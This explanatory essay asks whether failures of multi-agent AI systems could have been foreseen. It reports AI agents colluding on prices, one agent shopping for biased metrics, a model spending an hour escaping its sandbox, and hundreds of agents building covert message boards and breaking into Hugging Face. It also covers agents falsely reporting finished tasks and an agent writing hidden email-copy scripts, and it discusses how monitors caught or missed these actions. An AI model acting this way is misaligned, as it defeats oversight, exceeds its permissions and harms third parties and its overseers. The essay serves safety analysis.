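A truce between agents is also not necessarily what their users would want. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the programming languages. In one, the agent working in Rust looked for measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust, while reminding itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other agents accepted defeat and abandoned the work their users had asked for. The agents had decided among themselves which of three people's contradictory orders would stand. In many of the peaceful runs, however, the agents explained the conflict and asked a person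 to step in, which is a much better result for oversight.

Anthropic built the conflict into this experiment and gave the agents enough access to lock one another out. The results therefore show how these models behave once they are in conflict, but do not measure how often a firm's agents would come into conflict.

Sometimes designers want agents to compete, and the failure is that they cooperate. Anthropic ran a pricing game in which three to eight agents sold goods with the same wholesale cost, each trying to maximise its own profit. Sellers who compete in such a game should undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately and had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round.

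Anthropic reports that the agents still colluded without any direct channel, matching prices to the penny through a public board of listings. This evidence is weaker, because competition can also lead sellers of identical goods to charge the same price. The markup over cost would be better evidence, but Anthropic gives no figure for it.

The two experiments suggest that general training in cooperation would not solve the problem, because the agents needed to cooperate more on the server and less in the market. An agent can tell these situations apart only if it knows what the people in charge want from the whole group.

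### Agents that adapt

The mechanisms so far could all occur on a system's first day, but others develop as agents respond to rules and to one another. Reid and colleagues give an invented example of a retailer with two agents, one rewarded for keeping products in stock and the other for limiting the money tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders more, so the cash agent delays the orders. The stock agent then starts marking every order as critical. The cash agent responds by requiring the chief financial officer's approval for orders above $10,000, so the stock agent places a series of $9,999 orders. The retailer loses its bulk discounts and alternates between shortages and surpluses, although each agent is meeting its own target.

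Adaptation makes it especially hard to list failures in advance. If the designers had tested the stock agent before the approval rule existed, they would have seen no split orders, because splitting orders had no benefit until the rule created one. Agents can adapt this way without retraining. One of them could record in the shared store that small orders go through faster, and the rest could read the note.

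But a rule may still reduce harm even if agents adapt to partly avoid it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a study of market manipulation in which a manipulative strategy could change to evade successively better detectors, but became less effective as it did.

Agents can also deal with one another by working separately. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. In the groups of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the shared code and those on Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but very few became part of the game. Many conflicted with other changes, and the agents abandoned them. Agents on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent stayed in its own files. Only agents on Sonnet 5 worked in shared files and still had a high acceptance rate. Assigning roles or appointing a chief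 executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

Agents do well working separately when the job allows it. Anthropic also had 45 agents running on Mythos Preview search 15 open-source projects for security flaws, with a forum where they could share what they learned. They found 266 flaws, while independent agents found 21 using about a quarter as much text. About half of the group's finds were in places where the independent agents had not been told to look, and in the code that both searched, the two approaches were about equally efficient. The group most likely avoided the game builders' failure because an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil anyone else's work, which suggests that the number of agents matters less than how much they depend on one another.

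### What the published lists contain

Several groups of researchers had listed failures of this sort before Anthropic published its experiments. Besides the two lists already mentioned, there is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, from Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*. The three lists come from very different material:

| List | What the researchers worked from | Entries | Example |
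|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Agents' incentives, with real events, earlier research and new experiments as illustrations | 3 failure modes and 7 risk factors | Conflict |
| Reid and colleagues (2025) | Research on agents that a single organisation controls, with invented business examples | 6 failure modes | Monoculture collapse |
| Cemri and colleagues | Records of 150 runs, which six experts studied until they found no new types | 14 failure modes in 3 categories | Step repetition |

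All three list types of failure. Even the entries in the "instances" column of *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, such as "feedback loops", are narrower types. MAST contains the most specific types, because Cemri and colleagues started from individual runs and generalised. They also had a narrower aim, which was to explain why groups of agents often perform little better than one agent. Collusion, for example, has no natural place in a list drawn from agents working together on a shared task.

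The two broader lists cover the mechanisms behind Anthropic's results fairly well. Both include errors that spread, similar agents that fail together, and agents with competing goals. Both appeared at least a year before Anthropic's post, so a designer who had read either one could have expected many agents to make the same choice, but probably could not have predicted 2.4 million requests for 117 jobs.

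The more recent *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives some idea of how many failed runs it takes to compile such a list. It sorts 3,211 failed runs into 6 broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs were enough to find all the broad and narrower categories, but on average only 81% of the detailed labels. Samples of 500 runs found 95%, and samples of 2,000 found 99%. The labels that needed the largest samples were very rare, and included an agent refusing to revise its view or misreading a tool's output.

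This is encouraging for anyone who wants to anticipate broad types of failure. But the percentages measure progress towards the 26 labels found in the full set, so they don't cover failures that never occurred in those 3,211 runs.

A list of failures drawn up for one setting can also be incomplete in another. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that work for different people and keep private information. Some of their failures have no counterpart in MAST, while three MAST entries, including step repetition, don't arise there. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in a more familiar setting, in which groups of agents estimated probabilities. Even there, one of the three failures examined matched no single MAST entry. However, the same paper finds that it may be feasible to predict from a system's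 design which MAST failures it is most likely to have.

In *Agentic Microphysics*, Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that a taxonomy can name collusion or herding but can't identify the rules of interaction that produce them, or the group size at which they begin. They propose experiments that vary one rule at a time, such as what agents can see or remember, to find out which conditions are enough to cause a failure. The invoice firm could have "a false note spreads" on its list and still not know whether its branching number is 0.8 or 1.5. It would have to measure that number in its own system, and again whenever it changed the model or let more agents read the store.

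## Were the agent failures of 2026 unforeseeable or only unforeseen?

Published lists and laboratory experiments give some idea of what agents might do. In 2026, AI developers also described what agents had done inside the developers' own systems. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, gave unusually detailed, dated accounts, so readers can check what its designers had assumed, what warnings they had, and when they noticed that something was wrong.

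### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of it inside the company. The model often kept working when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had stopped and returned to the user.

In one internal evaluation, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps, as part of a public contest. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a way out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in, and then made the public submission. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting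 entries cite it.

OpenAI says that its evaluations before deployment had not captured behaviour like this. However, it had built the sandbox to block outside access, so somebody had foreseen that an agent might try to get it. Anyone who read both sets of instructions could also have seen that they conflicted. OpenAI had apparently not foreseen that the agent would search for an hour, and a short test can't show what a model will do later in a long run.

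OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access. When it then replayed a small set of the old situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. One of the missed actions was a command to stop every process the model had permission to stop on its machine, which did nothing because it timed out. That rating seems too lenient, because it doesn't account for what the command could have done if it had run.

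The company concludes that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". This is the weakest of the three claims about lists, and it is very likely true. But the suite that failed was suited to models that worked for shorter periods, so we can infer little from it about how well a suite designed for long runs would do.

### The Hugging Face incident

On the day OpenAI published that account, its investigators found evidence that other OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been evaluating these agents' ability to attack software, and had left off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

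According to OpenAI's August technical report, each run had its own isolated environment, and the agents installed software through an internal package service instead of fetching it from the internet. The designers had considered unauthorised network activity, prohibited destinations and poor visibility into what a model was doing on the network. OpenAI does not name communication between agents among the risks, although it intended most agents to work in isolation from one another.

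The agents used the package service as a message board. The main events, as OpenAI dates them, were:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Left notes for one another during training | No known response |
| Around May 26 | Reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access |
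| June 26–27 | Gained administrator access to the package service | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders found the message board, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the administrator-level break-in, repaired the service and restarted the evaluations |
| July 8 | Built a new message board and reached the internet again | No known response |
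| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | No known response |
| July 19–20 | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led investigators to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

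The sighting in late May came about 46 days before the attack, and the June alert came 14 days before it. OpenAI's own dates therefore show that somebody knew in late May that the agents had got out. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has asked at what point someone should have known this. For this incident the dates answer his question, although Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* comments that no one seems to have an answer.

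### What the agents did as a group

The best evidence on the agents' collective behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations, so most never took part.

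The trouble grew out of impossible tasks in the evaluation, called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to turn a specified software flaw into a working attack. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. One agent asked for help with an impossible task. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had found the board and were using it.

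The agents soon began to divide up the work. One of them sent hundreds of assignments, and of 30 randomly chosen agents that Wijk and colleagues examined, nine had received a task that traced back to it. Some agents took part in experiments that put their own scores at risk because the results might help the others.

Messages also changed what agents were willing to do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped because Hugging Face was not its assigned target. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitating agent took this for authorisation and continued. A false claim can spread through a shared store, and here a false permission spread the same way. (Other agents refused to join, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.)

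This effort was pointless even by the agents' own standards. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had found them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, but as far as they understand, OpenAI had never implemented a check on how answers were found.

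The three researchers spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and let OpenAI redact non-public information. Their remit also excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's own response, which matters more for the question of foresight. So there is independent evidence of how the agents behaved, but the history of the warnings rests mostly on OpenAI's own account.

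### A deliberate search, and a strange case in October

Five months before the attack, another group of researchers had looked for failures that ordinary tests might miss. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how 20 AI researchers spent two weeks interacting, in both friendly and hostile ways, with agents that had persistent memory, email, a chat service, file systems and the ability to run commands. The study was exploratory, with no list to score the agents against. The researchers were looking for failures that appear when a language model also acts on its own, uses tools and communicates with several parties.

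In 11 documented cases, the researchers saw agents obey people who were not their owners, disclose sensitive information, damage the systems they ran on, use up resources without limit and pass unsafe practices to other agents. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise. Because the cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate a failure rate, but they did happen outside a simulation.

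They also show that by February 2026 somebody had already described unsafe practices that spread between agents, and even the partial takeover of a system. Hindustan Times mentions an earlier case, from December 2025, in which agents running on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency and open network connections. The broad types of failure at OpenAI were therefore foreseeable. OpenAI's designers could not have learned from either account that 700 agents might attack another company over the details of a scorer, but the accounts could have prompted them to ask the simpler question of whether agents from separate runs can leave messages for one another.

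A better candidate for an unforeseeable failure is an incident from an October 17 training run, which OpenAI disclosed on November 18. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes it. An agent was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. When its working text grew too long, the agent replaced it with a summary, which is routine. The summary was accurate, but the agent then looked for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find one, it assumed that a "colleague" had rebuilt its environment, and it wrote scripts to send hidden copies of outgoing email to an unauthorised address.

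OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the scripts before they did any harm, and they never ran. OpenAI suspects that the behavior was caused by training its models to resist prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, but says it is uncertain. If so, a measure against one failure helped produce another. It is hard to imagine a designer predicting this sequence, but "an agent copies email to someone who should not have it" is an obvious item for any list of possible failures.

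### Were OpenAI's designers surprised, or careless?

On one reading, the agents' collective behaviour in the Hugging Face incident surprised capable people. OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorisation. The company had tested the sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. OpenAI attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence" of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents.

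Some of this is convincing. The agents divided up the work, and one took another's "GO" for permission, through interactions that OpenAI had not intended to make possible. OpenAI believes that the habit of communicating through improvised channels began when it trained models to collaborate with a proper tool, and then carried over into settings without one, which nobody seems to have predicted.

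Rarity is a poor excuse for failing to anticipate a behavior in a system this large. If only one agent in 10,000 would start a message board, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents does so is about 86%, and the others can then find it. The combination was also not especially rare in practice. More than a fifth of the tasks had never been solved, OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and agents built message boards in May and again in July, about a day after the evaluations resumed.

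On the opposing reading, ordinary precautions and a prompt response would have prevented much of the harm. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". OpenAI had given many runs the same credentials for one service. Wijk and colleagues note that the service does not keep its users' activity separate, which a designer could have learned without predicting anything about agents. OpenAI also had software to monitor the models' written reasoning, but did not use it on the evaluations in question.

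California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 and called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has had the same problem. No court has tested the allegations, and a prosecutor has a strong incentive to make an accident look predictable.

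Cases at Anthropic support this reading more than the lawsuit does. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which it had mistakenly left models connected to the internet during security evaluations. In one, a model that was supposed to attack a fictional business reached a real one with a similar name, downloaded user data and deleted records. Checking the connection would have been enough to prevent this, so explaining it doesn't require a theory of emergent behaviour.

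Saying that agents "went rogue" suggests that the event began with the agents and that their makers were bystanders. In Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, security technologist Bruce Schneier compares this excuse to a dog owner's and answers, "It's your dog." He is right that an owner can be responsible for a bite without having predicted it. For the same reason, holding OpenAI responsible does not settle whether it could have foreseen what its agents did.

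### Ignored warnings and the benefit of hindsight

The sociologist Barry Turner studied a similar pattern in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), using official inquiries into British accidents. He described an "incubation period" before a disaster, when events that contradict people's beliefs about the dangers build up and nobody connects them. Each group has only part of the information, and a clear problem can draw attention away from a vaguer, more serious one.

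The weeks before the attack fit this description closely. One team saw the message board in late May, and responders came across it again on June 27. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not know about the board or grasp its significance. They fixed the clear problem, a broken and compromised package service. The repair happened to wipe the message board, which removed the evidence of the larger problem but left its causes in place.

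This counts heavily against calling the July attack unforeseeable. By June 27, OpenAI staff had already seen agents communicate across runs.

Turner relied on inquiries into accidents, however, so he could not compare the organisations involved with others that ignored the same sorts of signs and came to no harm. Hindsight makes this weakness worse. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people rated the endings they were given as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

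How far this excuses OpenAI depends partly on how clear a warning the June alert was. The evaluation asked agents to break into software, so an alert about agents probing a network would have looked much like the evaluation working properly. OpenAI read it that way, according to the lawsuit as summarised in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026). Nobody can say how clear the warning was at the time without knowing how many similar alerts were false alarms.

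But the responders didn't need to think an attack was likely to justify stopping the run. Suppose, with invented figures, that halting for a day costs £20,000 and a break-in at another company costs £5 million. If halting would prevent the break-in, it is worthwhile when more than one in 250 such alerts would otherwise lead to a break-in. The argument from hindsight is even weaker for July 5, because an administrator-level compromise is serious whatever happens next.

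However, stopping the evaluations was not enough. OpenAI interrupted them after the outage, and the agents were back on the internet about a day after the restart. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, is therefore stronger than the evidence. In its technical report, OpenAI says only that the early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and in its summary, published the same day, that they should have. An earlier response would have helped only if it had dealt with the shared service and the contact between runs, as well as the particular flaw that responders had found.

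The sighting in late May was probably the most valuable warning. The model behind most of the attack was still in training during the weeks when agents had a message board and internet access, and OpenAI found that the model's training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. Separating the runs in May might have changed what the model learned as well as what it could reach.

Hindsight affects OpenAI's reassurances too. The company says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. However, for its review of past runs, it improved its monitors specifically to recognise the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. A monitor should do well on a failure its makers have already studied. The email scripts are better evidence because automated monitoring caught them in a new situation, but one success doesn't show how many failures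 the monitoring missed.

### The weakness and the path

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the weakness in a system from the path by which agents reach it. The weakness was usually foreseeable, and the path often wasn't:

| Case | Weakness that designers could have found | Path that they had not foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| Long-running model | Conflicting instructions, and a sandbox that might have flaws | An hour of persistent searching |
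| Hugging Face | A shared service, with access to the internet, where separate runs could leave messages | Hundreds of agents working together to learn about a scorer |
| Email scripts | An agent able to write scripts that handle email | A search for an unrelated script after an accurate summary |

A designer could act on the middle column without knowing anything in the right-hand one. Giving each run its own copy of the package service, with no route to the internet or to other runs, would have blocked this message board whatever its purpose. OpenAI made narrower repairs in early July, removing the shared credentials from new runs and closing the routes it knew about. The agents then built a new board. According to Wijk and colleagues, they used only the permissions they needed to install software.

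The unforeseen path matters even when the engineering is good. A large company has thousands of shared services, and it is obvious only after an accident which one mattered. Some weaknesses, including flaws in software that OpenAI had not written, were unknown to everyone. A designer can assume that a sandbox will have flaws, but can't repair a flaw that nobody has found.

The path also determines how much harm a weakness does. An agent working alone with internet access might have downloaded a few files. Working together, agents made progress that Wijk and colleagues believe none could have made alone. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several of its clusters. The collective behaviour was a surprise in the sense that a designer who knew about the shared service, but pictured only one agent using it, could have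 found the right weakness and badly underestimated the harm it could do.

### Which failures become public

These cases are not a fair sample of agent failures. According to Infobae, the California lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times in testing and had made only 27 of the cases public. If so, the public record contains about a third of the cases the company knew about, and there is no reason to think those are typical.

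Some failures become public only because outsiders find them. *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports that researchers found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed its agents' activity there. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered and disclosed two other incidents, which it rated "critical", only months after they happened.

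The sample is biased in more than one direction. Failures that designers foresaw and prevented are nearly absent, because they leave no incident to publish. Failures that nobody has noticed are also missing, and these may include the strangest ones. Companies also differ in how much they disclose, so OpenAI's prominence here is weak evidence that its agents are worse than anyone else's.

Counts of incidents don't settle this question. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted an average of 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to August 7, just above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. But the Hugging Face attack became public during that period, and people report more incidents when they are paying attention.

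The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst. The logs would be more useful for judging foresight if they also recorded what the designers expected before each run. Otherwise investigators will have to reconstruct those expectations from the accounts of people who already know how the run ended.

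## What has safety engineering learned from incomplete hazard lists?

Before a chemical plant, aircraft or nuclear reactor goes into operation, engineers list the ways its design could fail. Researchers can later compare these lists with what went wrong. They can seldom do this for AI agents, because developers rarely publish what they expected before a run. The comparisons give some idea of how much careful people miss, and why.

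### How engineers search for hazards

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), as *Risk-Based Fault Detection Using Bayesian Networks* describes it, analysts break a system down into its smallest useful parts, list the ways each one can fail, and trace the effects up through the larger parts. In the invoice firm, they might begin with an agent that reads letters. It could misread an amount, skip a page or stop responding, and for each failure they would work out what the matching and payment agents would do next.

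A fault tree runs in the opposite direction, from one unwanted event, such as "the firm pays a stranger", back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Suppose a wrong account number enters the payment queue once in 1,000 payments, and the check before payment misses one wrong number in 100. If the two failures are independent, the firm will pay a stranger once in 100,000 payments. But if the checking agent relies on the same false note as the agent that wrote the order, it may miss nearly every wrong number, which would bring the rate close to one in 1,000. Engineers call this a common-cause failure because a single cause defeats both the system and its safeguard.

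A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the intended flow of work. Rausand (2005) describes it as a structured examination of a planned or existing process, in which a team uses guide words. The team applies words like "no", "more" and "reverse" to each flow, such as liquid in a pipe. In the invoice firm, "no payment" means an unpaid supplier, and "more payment" could mean two agents have paid the same invoice.

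Each method can miss a certain kind of hazard. FMEA takes parts one at a time, so analysts can easily overlook failures caused by interactions between working parts. A fault tree contains only the unwanted events and causes that somebody thought of. In a HAZOP, the team looks for departures from the design, so it may not notice that the design itself is wrong.

Software makes these gaps more serious. Nancy Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), points out that software seldom breaks. When it causes harm, it has usually done what its developers intended in a situation where that was unsafe. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) similarly observes that FMEA and fault trees deal with broken components, but most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions.

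### What the lists left out

One of the more detailed counts comes from a small Danish plant that separated methanol from another chemical. In *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982) applied several methods in turn while designing and building the plant, and recorded what each one added.

The hazard and operability study (HAZOP) found 35% of the roughly 200 significant hazards that the team eventually identified from the drawings. The team then took each step of the operating procedure and considered ten ways of getting it wrong, such as acting too early, too late or on the wrong object. This raised the total to 99%. A checklist built from about 2,000 accident reports took 20 minutes to apply and revealed one more hazard, and checks by safety officers found the rest. The HAZOP did poorly partly because the team carried it out before anyone had written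 the operating procedures.

When the team started up the plant, it found about 20 more hazards that nobody could have identified from the drawings. By that count, the desk analyses had found about 90% of the hazards. Most of the problems at start-up were small. For example, sunlight made the controller's display unreadable, and a valve that several engineers had inspected was the wrong way round. But one problem was serious. A single fault in the controller could open the valve at the bottom of the kettle and release boiling methanol. The team had noted a general version of this problem months earlier, but the note was ambiguous and the team had only partly fixed the problem.

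Taylor and colleagues distinguish the share of hazards found, which they put at 90%, from the share of expected losses found. The second share may have been much lower, because the open kettle valve could have done more damage than all the other start-up problems together. This is a small piece of evidence that the failures a list misses can be grave. The 90% is also accurate only if no hazards remained to be found, but the team wrote its report immediately after start-up and expected to learn more from several years of operation.

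Hazard lists in hospitals can miss quite ordinary failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) studied two teams that used FMEA to examine how staff gave two antibiotics. It compared the teams' lists with 22 incidents from the hospitals' database. Thirteen were of types the teams had listed. Of the other nine, seven were omitted doses and two were prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

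A missed dose is hardly an exotic failure. The incident reports also covered the three years before the teams began work in 2009, so the hospitals already had examples on file. The teams had not foreseen this type of failure, but it was plainly foreseeable. (Twenty-two incidents make a small sample, and staff don't report every error, so the true share could differ a good deal from 13 in 22.)

Teams also struggle to decide which failures matter. In FMEA they usually score severity, probability and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10, then multiply the scores. Shebl and colleagues object that the scores only rank failures, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. For example, scores of 3, 8 and 8 give 192. Raising the 3 to 4 adds 64, but raising an 8 to 9 adds only 24. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a similar difficulty in planning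 radiotherapy for lung cancer. One person listed 34 failure modes, and the wider team removed two and added four. For half of the original 34, team members' individual scores for severity, probability or difficulty of detection differed by more than five points.

Several sources suggest that analysts neglect unusual periods of operation. *Recipe for a Complete Process Hazard Analysis* (2017) claims that most analyses in the chemical industry cover under 10% of the hazards of start-up, shutdown and maintenance done while the plant is running. The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that leads HAZOPs, says that good ones find nearly all major accident scenarios, and that when they miss something, it is usually because the client did not agree to study those periods. The firm sells these studies, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the explanation fits the Danish results,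 where studying the operating steps revealed most of the hazards. *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (2009), which uses accidents investigated by the US Chemical Safety Board, also attributes undetected hazards to misuse of the methods.

The invoice firm also has unusual periods, such as the day it replaces the underlying model or restores the shared store from a backup. The agents quickly returned to the internet after OpenAI restarted its evaluations, which suggests that a restart needs its own analysis.

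The firm could also learn more by combining different methods than by repeating one. Taylor's *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* sets the standard that analysts should know which types of hazard they have and have not investigated. That seems a better target than a complete list, because the firm can meet it and plan around the types it has not investigated.

### Are some accidents inevitable?

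The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that in some systems even excellent analysis would not prevent every accident. His main example was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania.

The accident began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left the valves in their pipes closed. As pressure in the reactor rose, a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Meanwhile, an instrument reading led the operators to believe that the reactor system contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply that could have kept the core covered.

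Most of these problems were fairly minor on their own. According to *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011), Perrow used two properties of the system to explain how they became a disaster. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in unexpected ways that people cannot see or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part rapidly affects others, which leaves little time to correct it. Perrow thought that systems with both properties would eventually have accidents that nobody could foresee or prevent. He called these accidents "normal" because they come from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

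Perrow also warned that extra safety devices add complexity. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed for safety broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. He concluded that people should not build systems whose accidents would be catastrophic.

The invoice firm's shared store makes its system interactively complex. Whether the system is also tightly coupled depends on what happens after an agent orders a payment. If the money leaves at once, a false note can cause a loss within seconds. If the bank holds each order for a day, people have time to notice the error, though the agents' interactions remain just as hard to predict.

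John Downer, another sociologist, reached a similar conclusion in *"737-Cabriolet"* (2011), which examines a 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which a large section of a Boeing 737's cabin roof tore off, killing a flight attendant. Boeing's engineers had expected straps in the aircraft's skin to stop a growing crack and let the pressure escape safely, and they had tested this. But on this old aircraft, many small cracks had formed near one another and joined up, and the straps did not contain the tear.

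Downer calls such events epistemic accidents. They happen because engineers had good reasons to accept a belief that was false. Every test depends on assumptions about which conditions matter, and no team can test all of its assumptions, so some false beliefs will survive even in a careful organisation. Unlike Perrow's argument, Downer's also applies to systems that are neither complex nor tightly coupled, since one false belief about a simple part can be enough to cause an accident.

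Downer is more hopeful about designs that change little. When an aircraft reveals that its engineers believed something false, they can fix the design of every similar aircraft. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that airliners owe much of their safety to long experience with slowly changing designs. A firm that replaces its AI model every few months benefits far less from such experience.

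### How much could people have prevented?

Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial accidents, argued in *Was Three Mile Island a "Normal Accident"?* (2001) that ordinary management failures explain Perrow's own example better than Perrow's theory does. Eighteen months before the accident, a relief valve stuck open at the similar Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there also cut back the emergency water, but they recognised the problem in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then warned colleagues that other operators might make the same mistake, but no useful warning reached Three Mile Island.

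Much the same happened at OpenAI with the early sightings of the message board. Hopkins also objected that Perrow's concepts were too vague to show which systems his theory covered. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) likewise lists ambiguity about key concepts among the limitations of this debate.

Hopkins makes a strong case that Three Mile Island was preventable, but one preventable accident doesn't show that all such accidents are. The engineer's warning may also look clearer in hindsight than it did among all the other memos.

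A similar criticism applies to Downer's example. American investigators blamed the airline's maintenance programme for failing to detect the damage. Because the engineers' belief was false, the small cracks were more dangerous than anyone expected, but better inspections might still have found them.

A 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, shows more clearly when a reasonable but false belief is preventable. According to Leveson, everyone believed that a catalyst would not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid operators used to warm the reactor. Tests had originally shown this, but the catalyst's composition changed over the years and nobody repeated them. During a restart the two reacted, the pressure rose, and the reactor exploded. Until the explosion, the safety equipment had worked as designed. One protective system had made things worse by closing an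 outlet to keep liquid out, which trapped the gas.

Relying on the original tests was reasonable until the catalyst changed. Similar incidents had occurred at other Shell plants. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions that safety depends on and checking whether they still hold. The invoice firm might have confirmed in a March test that its agents ignore instructions hidden in suppliers' emails. If it replaces the model in June, it needs to repeat the test, just as Shell needed to retest when the catalyst changed.

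Other researchers studied organisations that appeared to run dangerous operations with very few accidents. Their examples of "high reliability organisations" included two aircraft carriers, US air traffic control and firefighting teams. They attributed this to agreement that safety matters as much as performance, a strong shared culture, learning from near misses, and extensive redundancy.

Dulac and colleagues reply that these organisations do not refute Perrow, because they are not complex and tightly coupled in his sense. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit the interactions between them and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay a landing or divert a plane. The space shuttle was very different. At any time it had more than 3,000 waivers that let it fly with potential problems unresolved, out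 of a little over 4,000 components in its most critical categories. (Dulac and colleagues are arguing for their own approach, but the contrast is a fair one.)

Agents whose behaviour nobody fully understands are more like the shuttle in this respect, but the firm can still copy the structure of air traffic control. Suppose it divides its agents into four groups of 25, each with its own store, and lets only a few checked facts pass between them. If each agent still adopts one false note in 50, the branching number falls to 24/50, or 0.48, and a false note reaches about two agents on average, including the first. Each group would then learn less from the other three.

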